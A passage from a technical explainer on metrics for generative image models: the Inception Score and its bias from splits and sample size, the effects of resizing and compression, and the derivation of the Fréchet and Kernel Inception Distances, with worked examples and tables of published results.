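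|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.915 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 9.909 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9.893 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.867 | 0.186 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.814 | 0.222 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.665 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.452 | 0.382 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.088 | 0.495 |

Every row uses the same images and network, yet the score falls by 8% from top to bottom. The fall closely follows the 1/N rule. A straight line in 1/N through the results for 10 and 20 splits predicts 9.914 for a single split, and the measured value is 9.915.

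Going from one split to the usual ten lowers the score by only 0.5%, which matters mainly for neighbouring entries in a results table. Other details of the set-up can matter more. Elsewhere in the note, Barratt and Sharma report 9.74 for the CIFAR-10 photographs with the PyTorch network and ten splits, against 9.87 here. If both figures describe the same photographs, something unexplained changed the score nearly three times as much as the splits did.

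Exponentiating each split before averaging has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If two splits have average KL divergences of 2.2 and 2.4, their scores are 9.03 and 11.02, with a mean of 10.02, while exponentiating the average divergence of 2.3 gives 9.97. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, averaging the scores always gives a result at least as high as exponentiating the average divergence. The excess is roughly half the square of the relative spread between splits. In the last row of the table it is about 0.15%, far too little to offset the loss from small samples, but it also makes the score depend on the number of splits.

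Barratt and Sharma's repair is to drop both the separate marginals and the exponential:

S(G) = (1/N) Σ KL( p(y|x_i) ‖ p̂(y) )

Here p̂(y) is the average label distribution over all N images, and the sum runs over those images. The code can still process the images in batches, but the batch size no longer affects the result, which estimates ln IS in nats.

Most of the improvement comes from using a single marginal. Exponentiating once at the end would also give an answer that doesn't depend on batches, and would keep the familiar scale. Some bias remains because p̂(y) still comes from a finite sample. For the perfect ImageNet generator, the bias with 50,000 images falls from about 0.1 nats to 0.01.

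Barratt and Sharma suggest reporting the variance across individual images instead of across splits. Dividing its square root by √N gives an approximate standard error for the score. Neither this standard error nor the ± value usually reported from ten splits measures the score's bias. The ten split scores are all too low by about the same amount, so a small spread between them doesn't mean they are accurate.

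### Why real ImageNet photographs scored 64

Published scores for real ImageNet photographs differ by a factor of five.

| Reported by | Photographs | IS |
|---|---|---|
| Barratt and Sharma | Validation set, three networks | 63.0 to 65.9 |
| Brock and colleagues | Validation set, 128 × 128 | 166 |
| Brock and colleagues | Validation set, 256 × 256 | 233 |
| Brock and colleagues | Validation set, 512 × 512 | 241 |
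| Ravuri and Vinyals | 128 × 128 | 165 |
| Ravuri and Vinyals | Training set, 256 × 256 | 332 |

Some of this variation comes from image resolution. The Inception network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a 128 × 128 photograph has to be enlarged, which makes it blurry and harder to label with confidence. This is why the scores from Brock and colleagues rise with resolution and level off once the photographs are larger than the network's input. Ravuri and Vinyals got 332 from the training photographs, but their 128 × 128 score of 165 is almost identical to the validation score of Brock and colleagues, so it probably comes from validation photographs. If so, the jump from 165 to 332 reflects a change of photographs as well as resolution.

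Neither cause explains a score of about 64, but splits made in order of class would. With only 100 classes in each split, a network that recognised every photograph with certainty would score 100 instead of 1,000. (A network that makes mistakes can scatter images over the other 900 labels, so 100 isn't a strict ceiling, but it shows the scale of the effect.)

There is a good deal of evidence for this:

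- *inception score pytorch*, Barratt's own public scoring code, loads images in the order in which the data set supplies them, without shuffling, and PyTorch's standard folder loader supplies them one class at a time. The code then takes consecutive slices as its splits, as does *inception score*, a copy of the original TensorFlow code.
- The ten splits disagree far too much. Their standard deviation is 8.3 on a score of 63.0, or 13%. For real photographs at 128 × 128, Ravuri and Vinyals report 2.8 on 165, or 1.7%. Splits that contain different classes would vary more, because some would consist largely of dog breeds that the network confuses with one another.

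- The CIFAR-10 files store their photographs in mixed order, and the CIFAR-10 scores in the same note look normal.

This is still an inference. Barratt and Sharma don't describe the order of the photographs, and no published account confirms it. Shuffling the photographs and repeating the calculation would settle the question.

Later software avoids the problem. torch-fidelity, a library that calculates the Inception Score and related metrics, sorts the image files and then shuffles them by default, and TorchMetrics' implementation uses random splits.

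### The same bias in the Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then measures the distance between the two. For a perfect generator the true distance is zero, but the average feature vector of a finite sample always differs slightly from the true average, and an error in any direction increases the distance. Small samples therefore make the FID too high on average, while they make the Inception Score too low. Since a lower FID is better, both errors make a generator look worse.

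Chong and Forsyth show that the bias again has the form

E[ FID_N ] ≈ FID_∞ + c/N

where c depends on the generator. For the part of the FID that compares the two averages, the excess is the total variance of the generated features divided by N, so a generator with more varied output pays a larger penalty.

They tested this on several GANs by plotting the FID against 1/N. The points fell on straight lines, but the slopes differed a lot between models. They then trained two DCGANs, an early standard GAN design, with identical architectures. Without any change to the generators, the first had the better FID at one sample size, the two were about equal at another, and the second was better at a third. Papers of the time used either 10,000 or 50,000 images, so this choice could decide which of two similar models scored better.

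Borji advises in a 2021 update of the earlier review that the FID usually needs more than 50,000 images. Benny and colleagues proposed calculating an FID for each class, which would show where a generator fails, but ImageNet has too few images for this, with only about 1,000 training and 50 validation photographs per class. Ravuri and Vinyals considered such estimates unreliable for this reason. The Kernel Inception Distance has an unbiased estimate, but it is also noisy at these sample sizes.

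### Extrapolating to unlimited images

Since the bias follows a straight line in 1/N, researchers can estimate the score that unlimited images would give. Chong and Forsyth's procedure for the FID is:

1. Generate 50,000 images and store their feature vectors.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal intervals between 5,000 and 50,000.
3. For each size, take a random sample of the stored vectors and calculate the FID.
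4. Fit a straight line to the 15 results, with 1/N on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the value of the line at 1/N = 0.

Extrapolating FID to 1/N = 0 gives FID_∞, and the same steps give IS_∞ for the Inception Score. In the split experiment above, the line through the scores for 10 and 20 splits reaches about 9.92 at 1/N = 0, slightly above the 9.915 from all 50,000 images.

To check the method, Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and repeated this 50 times for each model. The predictions were close to the measured values. They couldn't directly check the FID for an unlimited number of images, but different ways of sampling gave similar estimates. Spacing the sample sizes evenly in N worked better than spacing them evenly in 1/N, which uses many small, noisy samples.

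Extrapolation doesn't remove the bias completely. No estimate of the FID from a finite sample is unbiased for every distribution, and terms that shrink faster than 1/N remain. Chong and Forsyth found these terms very small in practice. Estimates of IS_∞ vary more between runs than estimates of FID_∞.

Choosing the generator's random inputs more carefully reduces this noise. Ordinary random points leave clumps and gaps, whereas the points in a Sobol sequence are spread evenly. Over 50 runs with BigGAN on ImageNet, using Sobol points cut the standard deviation of the 5,000-image Inception Score from 2.14 to 1.64, and that of the 50,000-image FID from 0.056 to 0.042. The improvement is modest, and the method requires control of the generator's inputs, so unlike extrapolation it can't be used on a folder of finished images.

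### Resizing and file formats

Errors from image processing, unlike the bias from small samples, don't shrink as the sample grows. Every image must enter the network at 299 × 299 pixels. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) examined the effects of shrinking larger images to that size.

Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels across to 299 makes each new pixel stand for a patch about 3.4 pixels wide. Good resizing code, such as that in the Python image library PIL, takes a weighted average over the whole patch, widening its filter as the reduction gets larger. The common TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of the FID used a filter of fixed width, which ignored many of the pixels in each patch. This caused aliasing, the jagged edges and noisy texture that Parmar and colleagues show in hair and glasses.

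They measured the effect by resizing the same set of 1,024 × 1,024 face photographs twice, once with PIL's bicubic filter and once with a different resizing function. The FID between the two resized sets should be close to zero. They also generated faces with StyleGAN2, a strong GAN, resized these with each function, and compared them with the PIL-bicubic photographs.

| Resizing function for the second set | FID, same real photographs | FID, StyleGAN2 faces |
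|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| No filter (keeps single pixels) | 7.43 | 10.67 |

When the same photographs are resized in two different ways, the FID between the two sets is higher than the FID between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones resized the same way. Recent methods on this data set usually differed by less than 1 point of FID. Resizing can easily differ when one group publishes feature statistics for the real images and another uses a different library to calculate them for generated images.

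Resizing both sets with the same poor code avoids the mismatch but makes the metric less sensitive. StyleGAN2's FID on the faces is 2.98 when both sets are resized with PIL bicubic, 2.75 with the TensorFlow or PyTorch function, and 2.68 with no filter. Parmar and colleagues argue that good resizing keeps more of the original detail, so the FID reflects more of the differences between the sets. They also show that the choice of resizing function can change which saved version of a model, or which of several methods, has the best FID.

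Resizing the training data causes a different problem, because it changes what the generator learns to imitate. Parmar and colleagues reduced the face photographs to 256 × 256 with four resizing functions and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The average FID was 6.21 for models trained on the properly filtered photographs and 4.82 for those trained on the unfiltered ones. The damaged photographs are probably easier to imitate, so poor resizing can produce a better (lower) FID.

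File compression has similar effects. Saving the 256 × 256 face photographs as JPEG files at PIL's default quality of 75 gave an FID of about 21 against the same photographs saved without loss, although people can't see the difference. A StyleGAN2 model trained on church photographs that were already JPEGs at quality 75 produced images with an FID of 4.00, and compressing those images to quality 87 improved the score to 3.48. The model had learned to reproduce only some of the compression marks in its training data, and compressing its images added more.

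Parmar and colleagues focus on the FID, but the Inception Score uses the same network and needs the same resizing. Aliasing affects only images larger than 299 pixels across, so it doesn't change scores for CIFAR-10 or for ImageNet at 128 or 256 pixels, but it can affect scores at 512 and above.

"On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" recommends resizing filters that widen with the reduction factor at every step, and lossless PNG files for new training sets. It also introduced clean-fid, a library with a fixed resizing method and ready-made statistics for common data sets. The developers of torch-fidelity explain that the older methods persist because quirks of the first TensorFlow code, including how it resized images, became part of the accepted definition of the metrics. Anyone comparing a new model with published results has to account for them. With the better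 resizing, StyleGAN2's faces have an FID of 2.98, about 8% worse than the 2.75 that the older code gives for the same images.

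## The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Inception Score is calculated without real images, so a generator can raise its score by producing images less like the photographs it should imitate. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a generative model's output should match the observed data, so any distance between the distributions of generated and real images can serve as a measure of performance. They called the absence of real-image statistics a drawback of the Inception Score and proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as an improvement. The rest of their paper is about a way of training GANs in which the generator and the discriminator learn at different speeds, and they used the FID to compare it with ordinary training.

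### From equal distributions to two statistics

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, so a usable distance has to work from samples. Heusel and colleagues started from a standard fact about probability distributions. The distributions p_g and p_r are equal if and only if

E[ f(x) ] for generated images = E[ f(x) ] for real images

for every function f in a set rich enough to build all the others. When x is a single number, the powers of x are the usual choice. The average of x is the mean, and the average of x² then fixes the variance. The average of x³ adds information about lopsidedness, and higher powers describe the shape in more detail.

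Applying this to images took two simplifications. Heusel and colleagues replaced the pixels with the Inception network's feature vector, so that the functions describe what is in a picture instead of the brightness of single points. They then stopped at the second power, which they described as a practical decision. For a feature vector, this leaves the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.)

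After these simplifications, the "if and only if" no longer holds. Equal distributions always have equal means and covariances, but two different distributions can share them, so a generator can have an FID of zero without matching the data.

### The formula, step by step

The FID is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average feature vectors of the real and generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The power ½ means the matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. The calculation runs as follows:

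1. Run every image in the reference set through the Inception network, and store the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer.
2. Average these vectors to get μ_r, and calculate Σ_r, a table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Generate 50,000 images and calculate μ_g and Σ_g in the same way.
4. Subtract one average vector from the other, square the 2,048 differences and add them up.
5. Add the trace term.

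Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference. Researchers need to do steps 1 and 2 only once for each data set, so they can track the FID during training. Heusel and colleagues did this every 1,000 updates for one of their GANs. A covariance matrix of this size contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, and estimating them from 50,000 images introduces errors that contribute to the FID's sample bias.

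The FID uses feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, from which the Inception network computes its class probabilities. Two pictures of a fox can get identical labels and still have different feature vectors.

The trace term is easier to follow when the features vary independently of one another. For one feature with standard deviation σ_r in the real images and σ_g in the generated ones, it becomes

σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_r σ_g = (σ_r − σ_g)²

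Each feature then adds the squared difference between the two means and the squared difference between the two standard deviations, and the FID is the total over all 2,048 features. When features are correlated, the full matrix formula also accounts for differences in their correlations. For example, if two features each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.9 in the real images and zero in the generated ones, the pair adds 0.61 to the FID even though each feature matches individually. This could happen if a generator drew convincing ears and fur but combined them on the wrong animals.

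Despite its name, FID is a squared distance, so a generator with an FID of 4 is twice as far from the data as one with an FID of 1.

The same formula reverses the order in Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, where the Inception Score ranked the true distribution last. The true data have mean 0 and variance 3. The table shows the formula applied directly to the numbers, without an Inception network, and adds one more generator in the last row.

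| Generator | IS (higher is better) | Squared Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 1.22 | 0 |
| Normal distribution centred on 0, variance 20 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Uniform distribution from −100 to 100 | 1.97 | 3,136 |
| Only the numbers −10 and 10, equally often | 1.999 | 68 |
| Only the numbers −1.73 and 1.73, equally often | 1.31 | 0 |

The true distribution now has the best possible value, and the uniform distribution, which had nearly the highest Inception Score, is by far the worst. The last row shows a limitation of comparing only the mean and variance. A generator that outputs only two numbers can match both exactly, which gives it a distance of zero.

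Because the FID compares generated images with real ones, it also corrects the Inception Score's preference for evenly spread classes. Suppose one feature has a mean of +3 for dogs and −3 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the real images are 90% dogs and 10% cats. A generator that reproduces those proportions adds nothing to the FID. One that makes equal numbers of dogs and cats adds about 7, although its Inception Score is higher.

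### Why the formula assumes a Gaussian

If we picture two distributions as piles of sand, the squared Fréchet distance between them is the smallest possible average of the squared distances that the grains travel when we move one pile into the shape of the other. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet, who was developing a proposal by Paul Lévy. Machine learning researchers often call the Fréchet distance the Wasserstein-2 distance.

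The Fréchet distance is hard to compute for most distributions in 2,048 dimensions, but for two Gaussians the formula above needs only their means and covariances. *TREND* (Lee and Lee, 2021) proposes a rival metric based on a different family of distributions, and it drops the Fréchet distance because it is too complex to calculate outside the Gaussian case.

Heusel and colleagues gave a different justification for the Gaussian. It has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so choosing it assumes as little as possible beyond those two statistics. This is a good reason to pick a Gaussian if only the mean and covariance are kept, but it is not evidence that Inception features follow one, and later tests found that they do not.

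Even when the features are not Gaussian, the formula gives the lowest squared distance that two distributions with those means and covariances could have. Apart from sampling error, the FID can therefore understate the distance between the real and generated feature distributions but cannot overstate it.

### A worked example of lost variety

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that the FID, unlike the Inception Score, penalises a model that produces only one image per class.

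Suppose the data contain two equally common classes and 101 independent features. One feature separates the classes, which are centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 features, which might describe pose, lighting or background, are unrelated to class and each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A collapsed generator produces one image for each class, and every feature of that image is at the class mean.

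In the class feature, the real images have a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, so their standard deviation is about 3.162. The collapsed generator's images lie only at −3 and +3, so their standard deviation is 3. The means are equal, so the feature adds (3.162 − 3)², or about 0.03, to the FID.

In each of the other 100 features, the standard deviation is 1 for the real images and 0 for the generated ones. Each feature adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the FID, so together they add 100.

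The table compares this generator with three others. The Inception Scores come from the best possible classifier for these data, which uses only the class feature.

| Generator | FID from the class feature | FID from the other 100 | Total FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 |
| One image per class | 0.03 | 100 | 100.03 | 2.00 |
| Half the real spread within each class | 0.01 | 25 | 25.01 | 2.00 |
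| Only one class, with full variety | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 | 1.01 |

The collapsed generator has a slightly higher Inception Score than the real data because a few real images fall near the class boundary. The other 100 features do not affect the labels, so the score is the same however much they vary.

The class feature contributes almost nothing to the FID here because the Gaussian approximation treats the two classes as a single wide bell curve. Most of the curve's width comes from the gap between the classes, which the collapsed generator reproduces. The mean squared distance from a real image to the centre of its class is about 1 in this feature, so the Gaussian formula misses about 97% of the loss of variation within classes. The FID is high because pictures of the same class differ in many other features.

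This depends on the Inception network keeping information beyond an image's class. The network is trained to name the class, and if it threw away everything else, the FID would have only features like the class feature, where a collapsed generator looks nearly perfect. The last pooling layer evidently keeps a good deal of other information. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) looked for the directions in feature space, meaning weighted combinations of features, that contribute most to the FID between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and real photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. One direction mainly tracked how simple the composition was, and another combined brightness, weather and whether the scene was indoors.

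The FID squares the difference in spread, so it is much less sensitive to a partial loss of variety than to a complete one. In the table, a generator with half the real spread adds a quarter as much as one with none. A generator with 90% of the real spread would add only 0.01 per feature, or 1 in total. Lee and Kim found a real example in the direction that combines brightness and weather, where the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs, and therefore about 75% of their standard deviation. In the independent case, that loss adds (1 − 0.75)², or about 6% of what a complete loss would add, even though nearly half the variance is gone.

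Lee and Kim also showed that the FID divides exactly into contributions from separate directions, even if the original features are not independent, provided the directions are at right angles to one another and cover the whole space. The Stable Diffusion images had an FID of 14.6 against COCO, of which the composition direction accounted for 24% and the next two directions for 3.8% and 2.5%. The largest contribution came from a shift in the average towards simple pictures of a single subject, not from lost variety. Many COCO photographs show cluttered scenes.

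The example with 101 features therefore shows only one way to get a high FID. A generator's FID can also be high because its average image differs from the real average, or because its images vary too much, since (σ_r − σ_g)² is the same whether the spread is too large or too small by a given amount. The total doesn't distinguish between these causes.

In this example, the generator that omits a whole class has an FID of 13.7, far better than the 100 of the generator that repeats two images, while the Inception Score ranks them the other way round. The FID's ranking would reverse if only a few features were unrelated to class, so neither order is a general rule. The FID values are also specific to this example, because real Inception features do not have a standard deviation of 1.

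### Damaged photographs of faces

To test the FID, Heusel and colleagues took photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and damaged them in six ways, each at three increasing levels. They then calculated the FID between 50,000 damaged images and the full set of originals.

| Disturbance | What it does to the images | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blends each face with random noise | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
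| Gaussian blur | Smooths the image | Blur width 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Places five rectangles at random positions | Size 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 of the image |
| Swirl | Twists the centre of the face into a spiral | Twist strength 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns random pixels black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
| ImageNet contamination | Replaces faces with ImageNet photographs | 25%, 50%, 75% of images |

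To compare the two metrics, they needed the Inception Score to run in the same direction as the FID, with larger values for worse images. They did this by subtracting it from its maximum. Their argument for the maximum is short. In a batch of m images, each image's own prediction makes up 1/m of the average, so p(y) is never less than p(y|x)/m. The ratio p(y|x)/p(y) is then at most m, its logarithm is at most ln m, and the score is at most m. They defined

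Inception Distance = m − IS

This distance is zero only if every image in the batch shows a different class and the network recognises all of them with certainty, which is possible only if the batch size m is no larger than the number of classes. For a batch of 50,000 the bound is very loose, since the score cannot exceed 1,000. The looseness does not affect the test, because subtracting a score from a fixed number only reverses its direction.

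The FID rose at every step for all six kinds of damage. The Inception Distance fluctuated or stayed flat, and in the worst case it fell as the damage increased, so the more damaged faces got better Inception Scores.

The contamination test shows how this can happen. Suppose the network recognises every ImageNet photograph with certainty but gives every face the same label distribution, so that a batch of faces scores 1. If the faces' labels do not overlap with those of the photographs, replacing a quarter of the faces with ImageNet images raises the score to about 10, replacing half raises it to 63, and replacing three quarters raises it to 312. A generator trained on faces would therefore score much higher if it mostly produced buses and lizards. The real effect was probably smaller, because the network is less certain than this, but the formula still implies an increase. The FID worsens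 instead, because the features of buses and lizards are far from those of faces.

Noise and rectangles affect the score less predictably. The network labels a portrait by its accessories or background, and damage can change those labels without making them less confident or less varied. The score also cannot fall far. In Lee and Lee's comparison, images from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, two of the strongest face generators of their time, scored 4.7 and 4.8, and the minimum possible score is 1.

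Even on faces, however, the Inception Score can be somewhat informative. Lee and Lee also scored a model that tends to produce blurred faces, and it got 2.4. The FID ranks the three models in the same order, with 33.8 for the blurry model, 4.58 for StyleGAN and 3.09 for StyleGAN2. The two best models differ by about 2% in Inception Score and by a third in FID.

Heusel and colleagues concluded that the FID is consistent with human judgment. They showed that it rises as images are obviously damaged, and that generated faces visibly improve as it falls from 500 to 3, but they did not collect human ratings. They also used kinds of damage that generators rarely produce, such as black rectangles, and compared different amounts of one kind of damage, never one kind with another. Their test shows that the FID changes in the right direction on faces, a basic requirement that the Inception Score failed.

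### The same kind of test on ImageNet

Lee and Lee repeated the experiment with 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the Inception network. They applied Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and random erasing, which blanks out part of the photograph, and measured the FID between the damaged and original photographs.

| Damage | Level | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.05 | 189.5 | 7.95 |
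| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.10 | 145.7 | 21.34 |
| Gaussian noise | Variance 0.15 | 106.9 | 41.09 |
| Gaussian blur | Width 1 | 139.5 | 7.81 |
| Gaussian blur | Width 2 | 54.0 | 23.13 |
| Gaussian blur | Width 3 | 22.0 | 40.67 |
| Random erasing | 25% of the image | 66.3 | 44.27 |
| Random erasing | 50% of the image | 11.3 | 96.47 |
| Random erasing | 75% of the image | 3.1 | 127.24 |

Here the Inception Score falls at every step, as it should. Undamaged validation photographs score about 233 at 256 × 256, so even the mildest damage in the table lowers the score noticeably, and erasing three quarters of each picture takes it almost to its minimum. The score falls because the photographs show objects the network can classify, and damage makes its classifications less certain.

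The Inception Score can therefore detect some damage, but it fails when the images lie outside the network's classes, as on CelebA. The FID has the advantage there because it needs no meaningful labels and only compares the features of the generated images with those of the real ones. The features still come from a network trained on ImageNet, but on both data sets they were good enough to detect these kinds of damage.

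On ImageNet, the two metrics agree on whether each change makes the images better or worse, but not on how much. The heaviest noise and the heaviest blur have almost the same FID, about 41, but the Inception Score is 107 for the noise and 22 for the blur. Blur evidently makes objects much harder for the network to name than noise does, without moving the features any further from the originals. Erasing a quarter of the image gives a worse FID than the heaviest blur, but an Inception Score three times as high.

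Lee and Lee consider it an error that the mildest erasing gets a higher Inception Score than medium blur (66.3 against 54.0), because they think this is inconsistent with human judgment. They report no human ratings, however, and people might reasonably disagree about whether a sharp picture with a hole in it is worse than a blurred whole one. The steady fall in the score within each kind of damage is much stronger evidence than any ranking between kinds.

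### How the FID became the standard

Lucic and colleagues did much to establish the FID. They set out to compare seven GANs neutrally, and they checked the metric in several ways before relying on it.

Researchers estimated the FID of a perfect generator by comparing two sets of real images, one from the training data and one from the test data. With 10,000 images, the average FID was 1.25 for MNIST, 2.27 for CelebA, 2.60 for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and 5.19 for CIFAR-10. These values are above zero because of the FID's sample bias, and they varied little when the researchers drew new samples. A generator with an FID of 6 on CIFAR-10 would therefore be close to the best measurable result, while the same FID on MNIST would leave clear room for improvement.

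Lucic and colleagues next simulated missing classes. They took real images from one class, then from two, and so on up to all ten, and compared each subset with a separate set of real images. The FID was extremely sensitive to the missing classes. Because every image was real, the differences in FID came entirely from lost coverage.

Lucic and colleagues also recalculated the FID of many CelebA generators with VGG, another classifier trained on ImageNet, in place of the Inception network. The two versions ranked the generators similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This suggests that switching between two similar networks has little effect on the rankings, but they left open whether the rankings would hold with a network trained for a different task.

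They then trained the seven GANs on the four data sets, along with a variational autoencoder (VAE) for comparison. A VAE learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. For each model and data set, the researchers tried 100 random settings of values such as the learning rate, selected the setting with the lowest FID, and retrained the model with that setting 50 times from different random starts. The study took about 6.85 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. The table gives the average FID of the retrained models, excluding outliers.

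| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| NS GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

MM GAN and NS GAN use the two training objectives that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, and the other GANs use later variations. The models' ranking depends heavily on the dataset. WGAN GP is the best model on CelebA by a wide margin and the worst GAN on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues found no clearly dominant algorithm and no evidence that any consistently beat NS GAN.

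The table alone doesn't quite support the conclusion about NS GAN, because WGAN has a lower average on all four data sets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the difference is within the variation between training runs, but on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA it is several times larger. The better argument is about how much tuning the models need to reach these numbers. When the researchers allowed fewer settings, the models' best results were closer together, and a "bad" model could beat a "good" one if it had a larger search over settings. Settings that suited NS GAN on one data set also tended to work on others, while those for WGAN did not.

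"Are GANs Created Equal? A Large-Scale Study" recommended that researchers publish the distribution of FIDs for a stated computing budget instead of the best value. The lowest FID from many attempts is partly luck, as is the highest Inception Score. The FID made this easier to show because it gave usable numbers for images of digits, clothes and faces, which do not correspond well to ImageNet's classes.

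In the 2018 review, Borji rated the Inception Score and the FID on several desirable properties. They received the same ratings for telling generated images from real ones, detecting overfitting, agreeing with human perception and computational efficiency. They differed only in sensitivity to distortions, which Borji rated high for the FID and moderate for the Inception Score. The review illustrates this difference with the CelebA results of Heusel and colleagues, who invented the FID, so the rating rests largely on their own test, which used data that put the Inception Score at a disadvantage. Borji found no consensus on the best measure but thought the FID more plausible than most.

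In the 2021 update, Borji described the FID as widely adopted because it agrees with human inspection, is sensitive to small changes such as slight blurring, and can detect a loss of variety within a class. The Inception Score was still one of the two most common measures, alongside the FID. The update also lists versions for other kinds of data, which keep the formula but replace the Inception network. For instance, the Fréchet Video Distance uses features from a network trained to recognise human actions in video clips.

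Lee and Kim (2026) still call Fréchet distances the de facto standard, and they note that a metric with this status influences how models are designed as well as how they are evaluated. Some researchers now train generators to reduce the distance directly. *AdvFD* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that fine-tunes diffusion models on Fréchet distances calculated with fixed, pretrained networks.

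*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that real ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. It also reports that many recent generators reach 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their images from real ones.

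## Kernel distances, and separate measures of precision and recall

The FID compares only means and covariances. Kernel distances avoid this limitation by comparing images directly, without fitting a Gaussian. The FID is also a single number, so it can't show whether a generator's images look wrong or lack variety. Precision and recall measure the two separately.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the KID

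Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of images through the similarity of pairs. A kernel, k(x, y), is a function that gives a similarity for two feature vectors. The squared MMD is

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

If the generator matches the data, a real image is on average as similar to a generated image as to another real one, so the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the sets differ, images on average resemble their own set more than the other, and the result is positive.

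Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between Inception feature vectors with the kernel

k(x, y) = ( x·y / d + 1 )³

Here x·y is the dot product (the two vectors are multiplied number by number and the results added up), and d is the number of features, 2,048. To work through an example by hand, suppose there are only two features. The real images have the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the generated ones have (0, 2) and (1, 2).

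- The dot product of the two real vectors is 4, so their similarity is (4/2 + 1)³ = 27.
- The dot product of the two generated vectors is also 4, so their similarity is 27 too.
- The four real–generated pairs have dot products of 0, 2, 2 and 4. Their similarities are 1, 8, 8 and 27, with an average of 11.

The estimate is 27 + 27 − 2 × 11 = 32.

If the generator's two vectors happen to be the same as the real ones, (2, 0) and (2, 1), the average similarity across the sets rises to 31.0, and the estimate is 27 + 27 − 61.9, or −7.9. The estimate can be negative, unlike a true squared distance, because it leaves out the similarity of each image to itself. Including those terms would give exactly zero here, but it would make the estimate too high on average, because almost any two different samples from the same distribution would give a result above zero. Without them, the errors average out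 to zero. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses the KID to assess predicted microscope images, accordingly treats values near zero as no detectable difference.

Because the KID estimate is correct on average for any sample size, researchers can calculate it on small blocks of images and average the results. Comparing 50,000 real with 50,000 generated images requires about 5 billion similarity calculations, while comparing 100 blocks of 1,000 from each set requires about 200 million. Averaging FIDs over small blocks would not remove the bias that each has from its small sample. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 training photographs with the test photographs, the KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images, while the FID was still about 8 with 10,000.

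The KID also doesn't assume that features follow a Gaussian. Inception features are never negative, and about 2% of them are exactly zero, so a Gaussian can't be right. But the KID does not compare everything about the two distributions either. For a single feature, multiplying out the kernel gives

MMD² = 3 × (difference in average x)² + 3 × (difference in average x²)² + (difference in average x³)²

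The last term detects differences in lopsidedness, which the FID misses. Suppose the real values are −1 and 1, equally often, and a generator outputs 2 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet formula gives zero. Their average cubes are 0 and 1.5, so the squared MMD is 2.25. However, the generator that outputs only −1.73 and 1.73, which had a Fréchet distance of zero from Barratt and Sharma's data, also has a squared MMD of zero, because its average cube is zero, like that of the true data.

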